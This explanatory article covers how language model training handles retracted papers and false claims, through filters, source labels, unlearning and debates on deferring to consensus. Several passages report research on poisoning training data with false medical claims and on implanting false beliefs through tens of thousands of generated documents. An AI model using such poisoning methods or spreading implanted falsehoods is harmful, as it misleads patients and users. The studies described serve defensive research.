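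Developers usually set weights by choosing which documents to include and how often to repeat them. Leaving a document out gives it a weight of 0, and including it twice gives it a weight of roughly 2. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained a model on filtered web text in several languages and used most of the text at most twice. But when its filter kept only 10% of the Arabic text, it copied that text ten times to have enough. A strict filter can therefore raise the weight of whatever it keeps, including documents it should have removed.

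### What a quality filter can detect

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers use software to score them. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model then learned to imitate the ratings and scored the rest.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for a model called Solar Open. One filter removes garbled or repetitive text. Another scores how suitable each document is for teaching schoolchildren, and the developers kept only the top 50% in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next. A third selects topics such as science. None of these filters checks whether a document's claims are correct.

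Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much three such filters respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two filters' scores rose by more than 0.4. With a cut-off of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of pages that had failed passed after the rewrite.

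Some of that increase may be deserved, since a clearly organised page is easier to learn from. But the large model's ratings also seem too high. When students rated 100 of the pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap could be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

These filters are still useful. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that they improve models mainly by removing bad text, and that training on filtered text sometimes worked better than training on the high-quality examples used to build the filter. They can catch spam, garbled pages, and perhaps the random papers that SCIgen generated, but they can't detect whether the patients in a well-written trial existed. The *BMJ* stem cell trial would probably get the same high score before and after its retraction,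 because its text didn't change. A strict educational filter might keep the paper and drop the retraction notice, because the notice has little educational value for schoolchildren.

Looking papers up in a database works much better for retractions. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 in the research catalogue OpenAlex, which marked 392 as retracted. Yet the training collection peS2o contained about 8,800 of the 18,600 retracted health and biology papers that Gracia searched for. Developers could remove most such papers by checking titles and dates against a list of retractions. News stories and later papers that repeat the same claims would remain, and these are much harder to find.

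### Putting the source in front of the text

Developers can also keep a document and tell the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple way to do this:

- For the first 90% of training, put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document.
- Train the model to predict the words of the document, but not the address.
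- For the last 10%, use documents without addresses, so that the model also works without them.
- When someone uses the model, optionally put an address in front of the question to get answers that resemble text from that site.

An ordinary model learns one mixture of all its training text, whereas a model trained with web addresses can learn different probabilities for different sources. If the 80 confident passages about stem cells all came from news sites and the 20 cautious ones from reviews, the model could learn to assign more probability to confident claims after a news site's address and to cautious ones after a review publisher's. A developer could then put the review publisher's address before medical questions.

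Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and averaged their scores on ten standard tests:

| Training method | Tokens (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 160 | 55.7 |
| No addresses, more text | 240 | 56.7 |
| Addresses for the first 90% | 160 | 56.7 |
| Random strings instead of addresses | 160 | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 160 | 50.3 |

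Adding web addresses gave the same score as training on 50% more text. The gain was only one point, and each result comes from a single training run. But adding addresses also helped models of other sizes, up to 8 billion parameters.

The result for random strings is the most relevant to trust. Each website had its own string, which showed which documents came from the same site but gave no clue to that site's reputation. The model did just as well with these strings as with real site names, so the benefit did not depend on recognising respected names. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether the model had learned which groups of documents were useful or had only organised the text better.

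Web addresses influenced the model's answers after training. On a test of common-sense questions, its score rose from 54.7% to 60.9% when the address of a trivia site preceded the questions, and fell to 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. However, the questions had agreed answers, and the experiment did not test whether a medical journal's address would help the model judge a disputed trial.

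Later studies found that the type of label matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, but quality scores and broad topic labels didn't help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did help, though combining them with addresses brought no further gain. A label such as "high quality" may cover too many different documents to be useful.

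Labels used in training can also worsen results when a prompt lacks the label and is too short for the model to infer it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in tests on artificial languages with known rules, though labels improved results when the prompt was long enough. If models trained on real text behave the same way, this would be a problem for chatbots, because a question such as "Does this supplement prevent migraines?" gives few clues about what kind of source the answer should draw on.

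### Learning which label to rely on

To weight sources by reliability, a model has to learn more from text with some labels than from text with others. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed that a label can have this effect. They trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times in training. The rest was junk about people drawn from a pool so large that most never appeared and hardly any appeared twice.

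In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, junk in the training data reduced the amount of useful information the models stored by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction was only twofold. When each labelled biography appeared 300 times instead of 100, the models stored as much as they did from biographies seen 100 times without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that website names could have the same effect in real training data.

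However, "useful" in this experiment meant frequently repeated. A false biography that appeared 100 times would have counted as useful, so the experiment does not show that a model can identify a trustworthy journal. The experiment also used only invented text, with just two kinds of source.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested reliability more directly. They replaced famous people's names with random strings and wrote statements about which string stood for which person. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings.

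In the first stage, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on these statements together with questions and answers about the people. Statements tagged reliable always matched the answers, and those tagged unreliable never did. For example, if a statement tagged reliable said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model trained on new statements, some with each tag, but no questions and answers. It then answered questions about the new strings better if their statements had the reliable tag. The tags were the only clue to which statements to believe, so the model had learned to learn more from the source that had been right before.

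The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers also made the tags slightly less dependable, so that statements with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag 5% of the time. The model then relied more on a false statement with the reliable tag than on a true one with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false one. By the same process, a model could learn to accept an occasional false claim from a good journal over a true one from a poor journal.

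On some questions, though, statements with a tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the account above well, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it. They also used only toy datasets, so we can't assume that a model trained on the web learns a sensible ranking of journals this way.

Apparent authority made little difference in a test with a larger model and more realistic documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. It didn't matter whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Whether they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered much more. But all the documents supported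 the claim, so the test didn't measure how the model weighs a famous source against an obscure one when they disagree.

Labels could also help developers trace a model's knowledge back to its source. Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 study of source-aware training, in which Khalifa and others put an identifier after each document for this purpose. If a model could cite the paper behind an answer, software could check whether a journal had retracted that paper. This would not make the model rely less on the paper, and the software would also have to check that the model had cited the right one.

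### False text in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and trained models on the altered data. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, even a small amount of false information led to models that could harm patients.

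A small share of the whole collection can be a large share of its text on one subject. The study's supplement shows that terms such as those for depression and stroke appeared most often in the collection, while the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. Rare drug names are therefore easier targets, as bixonimania was, because the collection contains little other text about them.

Using only scientific sources would not solve the problem. Most of the medical terms in the collection already came from PubMed articles and abstracts, and PubMed also indexes papers that journals later retract. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. This can catch a false answer wherever the model learned it, but it could also flag a correct new finding that the database doesn't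 yet include.

False text in training data doesn't always have a measurable effect. Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts, many of them with uncorrected errors, with the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the erroneous version of a passage 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%, so the extra training did not make it more likely to prefer the errors. Finding a retracted paper in the training data therefore does not prove that the model treats its claims as true.

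### Documents that say they are false

If developers cannot remove every false document, they could put warnings on those that remain, such as a retraction notice on a paper. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every document that supported their false claims. One version said that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. Another also explained which parts were false.

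Warnings in the training documents weakened the model's belief only in outrageous claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as the claim about Roman concrete. Slocum and colleagues judged belief by whether the model used a claim in its answers, including in related tasks that did not mention it. When they showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised the warning, but it had still learned the claim from documents with the same warning.

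This result is worrying for retracted papers, because most of their claims sound plausible. By contrast, the larger models in Gracia's test almost always followed a warning label in the prompt. Gracia did not test whether the same label would work in training, and the experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests it might not.

However, the experiment was much more extreme than ordinary training on a retracted paper. Half of the training documents concerned a single false claim, and none argued against it. The claim usually took hold only after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, whereas most retracted papers have far fewer copies and citations. In real data, other studies may also contradict the claim. A warning might work better under those conditions, but developers should test that before relying on it.

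Slocum and colleagues found one way to prevent the model from learning the claims. They trained it on example conversations that began with the false facts and an instruction to pretend they were true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role rather than changed what it took to be true. To use this method, developers would have to rewrite retracted papers as role-play, and leaving them out would usually be simpler.

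### Removing a claim afterwards

Many journals retract papers only after a model has trained on them. Developers might then try unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it loses particular information. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan created SciUnlearn, a test of unlearning, in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). One part of the test uses 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, a collection used to train the OLMo models.

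For each claim, the researchers had GPT-5 write questions in several formats, including multiple choice and true or false. They checked that OLMo-3-7B could answer them, then divided the questions into two sets about the same claims. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claims themselves, the model's scores should have fallen about equally on both sets.

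The method with the clearest results is called gradient difference. It lowers

L = average log p(answer to forget) − λ × average log p(answer to keep)

The first term makes the retracted papers' answers less likely. The second term protects other knowledge, and λ sets its weight. The table shows how often OLMo-3-7B gave exactly the expected answer.

| Questions | Before | After forgetting set 1 | After forgetting set 2 |
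|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 88% | 45% | 55% |
| Set 2 | 85% | 78% | 44% |
| Claims in papers that the retracted papers cite | 87% | 86% | 68% |
| Other information in the retracted papers | 88% | 92% | 80% |

After training on the first set, the model's score fell by 43 points on those questions but by only about 6 on the reworded ones. Many of the questions offer two or four choices, so guessing might get a third of them right, and the model's 45% on the training questions is not far above that. It scored 78% on the reworded questions, which shows that it could still use most of the claims. A developer who tested only the questions used in training would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the claims.

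Training on the second set seems to have worked better, since the score on the first set fell from 88% to 55%. But the model also lost 19 points on claims from other papers that it was supposed to keep, so much of the drop was probably due to general damage to the model. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. That fairly describes the first case, though training in the second may have removed a little more than that.

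A different method lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 85% to 33% on the questions used in training and from 76% to 13% on the reworded ones. But the model's score on a broad test of knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%. Since 13% is well below what guessing would give, the model was probably avoiding the expected answers or replying in the wrong format, not simply lacking the information.

These experiments used fairly small models and only 91 retracted papers, and methods that work on a model's internal representation of a claim might do better. But even a model that completely forgot a retracted paper would not warn someone who asked about it, and it could repeat the paper's claims after retrieving a news story about them.

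### Comparing training with retrieval

Retrieval is much faster to correct than training data. A search tool can stop using a paper on the day its database records the retraction, whereas a change to the training data affects only the next model. Developers also can't make people replace a model they have already downloaded. Because retractions tend to come late, any training collection will include some recent papers that journals will later retract.

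The work needed to weight sources in training varies widely. Removing papers already on a retraction list takes little work, and most web collections already include the addresses that Gao and colleagues used as labels. When they instead had a language model write a topic label for every document, the labeling took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself. Retraining a large model to correct a single claim would make no sense. Retrieval adds a small amount of computing to every question, and someone has to keep the database accurate.

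Training still matters for systems that search, because a model needs background knowledge to understand what it finds. It also has to use the labels on retrieved documents well, which it can learn through further training. These skills will apply to future papers too, so teaching them is a better use of training than trying to teach the status of every paper.

A model without an internet connection usually has to rely on what it learned in training, which is a poor way to find retractions. The models Thelwall tested missed even most of the prominent ones. A developer could include a copy of the Retraction Watch database for the model to search offline, since it lists tens of thousands of papers but would fit easily on a phone. The copy would gradually go out of date, but replacing one file is far easier than retraining the model.

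## Whether a model should defer to consensus, judge for itself or report both

Even with good sources, a chatbot has to decide what to say when a new paper contradicts a scientific consensus. It could give the consensus view, side with the paper if it judges the evidence strong enough, or describe both and explain how well supported each one is.

### Adopting the consensus

The argument for deference has four premises:

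- Experts on a question are more likely to be right about it than an outsider who looks at the same evidence.
- When nearly all the experts agree, their shared view is at least as reliable as the view of a typical expert.
- An outsider can find out what experts agree on more reliably than they can evaluate the evidence.
- People who want true beliefs should use the most reliable method they have.

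An outsider should therefore believe what the experts agree on. The philosopher Michael Huemer defended a similar argument in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compared adopting the experts' view, examining the arguments oneself, and withholding judgement. He argued that examining the arguments oneself is usually less reliable than trusting the experts, because they have examined them too, with more knowledge and time.

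In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski went further and argued that an authority's belief should replace an outsider's own reasons, not just be added to them. Suppose experts are right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and an outsider about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the experts will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If the outsider defers in all but a random tenth of the disagreements, the outsider's accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%.

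People have reasons for overriding experts, though. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who sets aside all their own reasons can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. In *Epistemic authority* (2020), Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more careful version of deference, in which an expert's judgement undermines an outsider's own reasons about the subject but not their reasons for doubting the expert. On this view, a patient should drop their homemade theory about how a drug works, but should still consider the doctor's financial interest in the drug if they discover one.

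This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's argument that good reasons screen off authority. With C for the consensus and M for the outsider's own reading of the evidence, complete deference means

P(T | C, M) = P(T | C)

The equation holds if the experts have already considered everything in M, but fails if M includes a strong paper published after they formed their view. NICE's guideline on cannabis, for example, can't account for evidence from a trial that started later.

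The most serious objection to deference is that it slows the correction of mistakes. Doctors who followed the consensus on stomach ulcers were wrong for about thirty years. Defenders can reply that outsiders should defer while specialists keep testing the accepted view. This is a good reply for a chatbot that advises patients, but a weaker one for a chatbot that helps researchers choose experiments or review manuscripts. Treating the consensus as final in that work would discourage the studies most likely to reveal an error. If scientists learned the accepted view from a chatbot, their agreement would also not be independent evidence for it, although a survey would count it.

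### Judging the evidence

Supporters of independent appraisal hold that evidence makes a claim likely, whether or not many people accept it. A reader who can tell strong evidence from weak can sometimes improve on the experts' view when the experts have overlooked something or not yet caught up with it. Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that experts' incentives can leave mistakes uncorrected even when outsiders can see them. One of his examples is his wife's winter depression, which an ordinary light box had not cured. He filled their home with far more light than the standard treatment uses, and reports that it worked. One recovery is weak evidence, but the treatment was cheap and fairly safe, so he did not need strong evidence to try it.

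A model needs to be very accurate to overrule a reliable consensus. Let c be the probability that the consensus is right, s the probability that the model rejects a mistaken consensus, and f the probability that it rejects a correct one. The model's rejections are right more often than wrong only if

s ÷ f > c ÷ (1 − c)

The table assumes that the model catches 80% of mistaken consensus claims.

| Chance that the consensus is right | Ratio needed | Highest tolerable rate of false rejections |
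|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.8% |

Nobody has measured these rates for current models, but related tests are discouraging. Gemma reported clear errors in almost every paper Thelwall gave it, and even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol assigned unreliable probabilities to biological hypotheses.

A model can, however, become less confident in a consensus without rejecting it. In the earlier odds calculation, one good paper raised the probability of an unlikely claim from 1% to 14%. A model could update this much and still tell people that the claim is probably false. This is a moderate form of independent appraisal, in which the consensus supplies the starting probability.

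A chatbot's mistakes are more dangerous because so many people use it. Suppose a million patients each ask a different doctor about a new trial, and each doctor has a 5% chance of misreading it. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, about 50,000 patients get bad advice, and most of them could discover the mistake by asking another doctor. If all the patients instead ask one model with the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that nearly all of them get bad advice, and asking the model again may not help. The expected number of misled patients is the same, but the worst case is much worse. A model that defers to consensus has this problem too when the consensus is wrong. However, a developer can correct one model faster than anyone can retrain a million doctors.

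### Why proofs are different

The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that models should always defer to consensus. Claude found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, and a model that treated such working assumptions as settled would have had no reason to look for such an algorithm.

Skill at proving theorems doesn't carry over directly to judging empirical studies. A model searching for a proof can fail many times without misleading anyone, because a program such as Lean can reject the failures. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify. If a model assesses a clinical trial 500 times and gets different answers, no program can determine which is right.

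The evidence needed to judge a trial may also be missing from the paper. Better reasoning can't reveal whether the researchers left out an unfavourable outcome if no document mentions it. Mathematical ability helps more with the parts of a study that software can check. A model could recalculate a p-value or find a repeating pattern in a data file, as Nick Brown did for the stem cell trial, and anyone could confirm the result. A check like this gives a model a much better case for departing from expert opinion than its overall impression does.

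### Reporting both without false balance

Reporting both helps because people ask the same question for different reasons. A patient with no good treatment left might want to know about a promising trial even if the guidelines advise against the drug. A model can often describe the consensus and the trial accurately even when it can't tell which is right. If it also explains why each is strong or weak, the patient or a doctor has a chance to notice a mistake.

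However, presenting two descriptions side by side can make a weak claim look respectable, a problem journalists call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it.

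Readers can still misjudge a consensus when they are given the numbers. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers, and were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. A chatbot that writes "97% of experts disagree" and then gives the other 3% a full paragraph could have the same effect.

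A good answer would start with the most likely conclusion and give the dissenting paper space in proportion to its strength. A chatbot could say that an unlikely claim supported by one good paper is probably false, then mention the paper and the replication that would make the claim more convincing.

Reporting both views still requires judgement, because someone has to decide how strong each side is. A model that appraises studies poorly could use ratings from a systematic review when one exists, but a new paper often has no rating. Reporting both does let readers see what evidence the model relied on, which a bare verdict doesn't.

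### Three tests

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues, who reported that a bacterium from a Californian lake could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. All other known life uses phosphorus. A reader who deferred to the consensus would have been right to reject the claim immediately. A skilled reader who judged the paper independently would also have rejected it, and the microbiologist Rosie Redfield published a detailed criticism of the methods within days. But a less skilled reader who trusted the journal could easily have accepted the claim. Two teams published contrary results in 2012, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, so a search for a retraction notice would have found nothing for more than 14 years. A good report in 2010 would have said that the claim was almost certainly wrong and that other laboratories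 should test it.

Deference is much less useful in a fast-moving field. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. The WHO later did. A chatbot that treated the March statement as scientific consensus would have confidently repeated an official mistake. Specialists disagreed, so there was no consensus to adopt. A model that judged for itself might have taken airborne spread seriously, but much of the early evidence came from individual outbreaks that had more than one possible explanation. The best answer would have reported the disagreement, which is not false balance when experts are divided, and added that opening a window was an easy precaution.

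Independent appraisal works best when a sound result appears in an obscure journal and readers can check it. In 2014 Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. In one version, if darts land in a bell curve around the shared centre of two symmetrical shapes, the chance of hitting both shapes is at least the product of the chances of hitting each. Royen published the proof in the little-known *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, and many specialists did not hear of it for years. A model that followed their opinion would have kept calling the problem unsolved, and a system that ranked papers by prestige might never have shown it the proof. A model that could check the proof would have been right to accept it.

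A sound clinical trial in an equally obscure journal would be harder to recognise. The reader could still give it credit for a large sample and a plan published in advance, and look for a replication. A chatbot should report those strengths and whether the trial has been replicated. It should also explain that experts have said little about the trial because few have examined it, not because they rejected it.

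### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

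In the new text, OpenAI also warns that a model deciding for itself what people "really" want "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This warning concerns people's wishes and society's choices, so it doesn't stop a model from assessing a scientific study. An update two months earlier is more relevant to refuted papers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a retracted finding that a question takes for granted.

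Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. Where there are several views, models should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is a sensible rule against false balance, but it doesn't mention journals or specify whose acceptance counts. It also doesn't cover cases where acceptance and evidence conflict, as they did when Marshall first argued that bacteria caused ulcers. Users and developers can override the rule, although OpenAI limited this in ChatGPT.

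The same version also bars models from changing the facts in an answer because of how someone phrases a question. Llama-3.1-8B would probably not meet that standard, since it asserted the consensus on climate change more strongly to sceptical users.

Anthropic gives a model more room to judge for itself in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also rejects false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The rule about official bodies would have helped a model assess the WHO's statement on airborne spread. But an official position is not the same as a scientific consensus, and the rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before Claude departs from either.

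Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the rules are evidence of what the developers want but not of how a chatbot will treat a paper from *Nature*.

Elon Musk's company xAI has given its chatbot Grok much more direct instructions to think independently. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI warned Grok in one prompt not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 xAI told it to assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated. Later that month, according to software developer Simon Willison, the company added that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

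An instruction to be independent doesn't give a model the skill to judge evidence, and it can make the model easier to steer. The Decoder reports that in tests by The New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. After xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, Grok claimed that data since 2016 linked the left to more violent incidents. These were political questions, and some of the new answers may have been better than the old ones. But the evidence about violence since 2016 did not change in a few days, so a different answer would have come from the prompt.

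### The US rule for government purchases

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed that July, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. One of them, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

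The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty favours reporting both positions when good sources conflict. However, the principle does not mention journals or scientific consensus, or specify which information is reliable. If a paper in a famous journal contradicts a mature consensus, one developer could treat the paper as reliable information that the model must mention while another treats the question as settled, and both could argue that their models comply.
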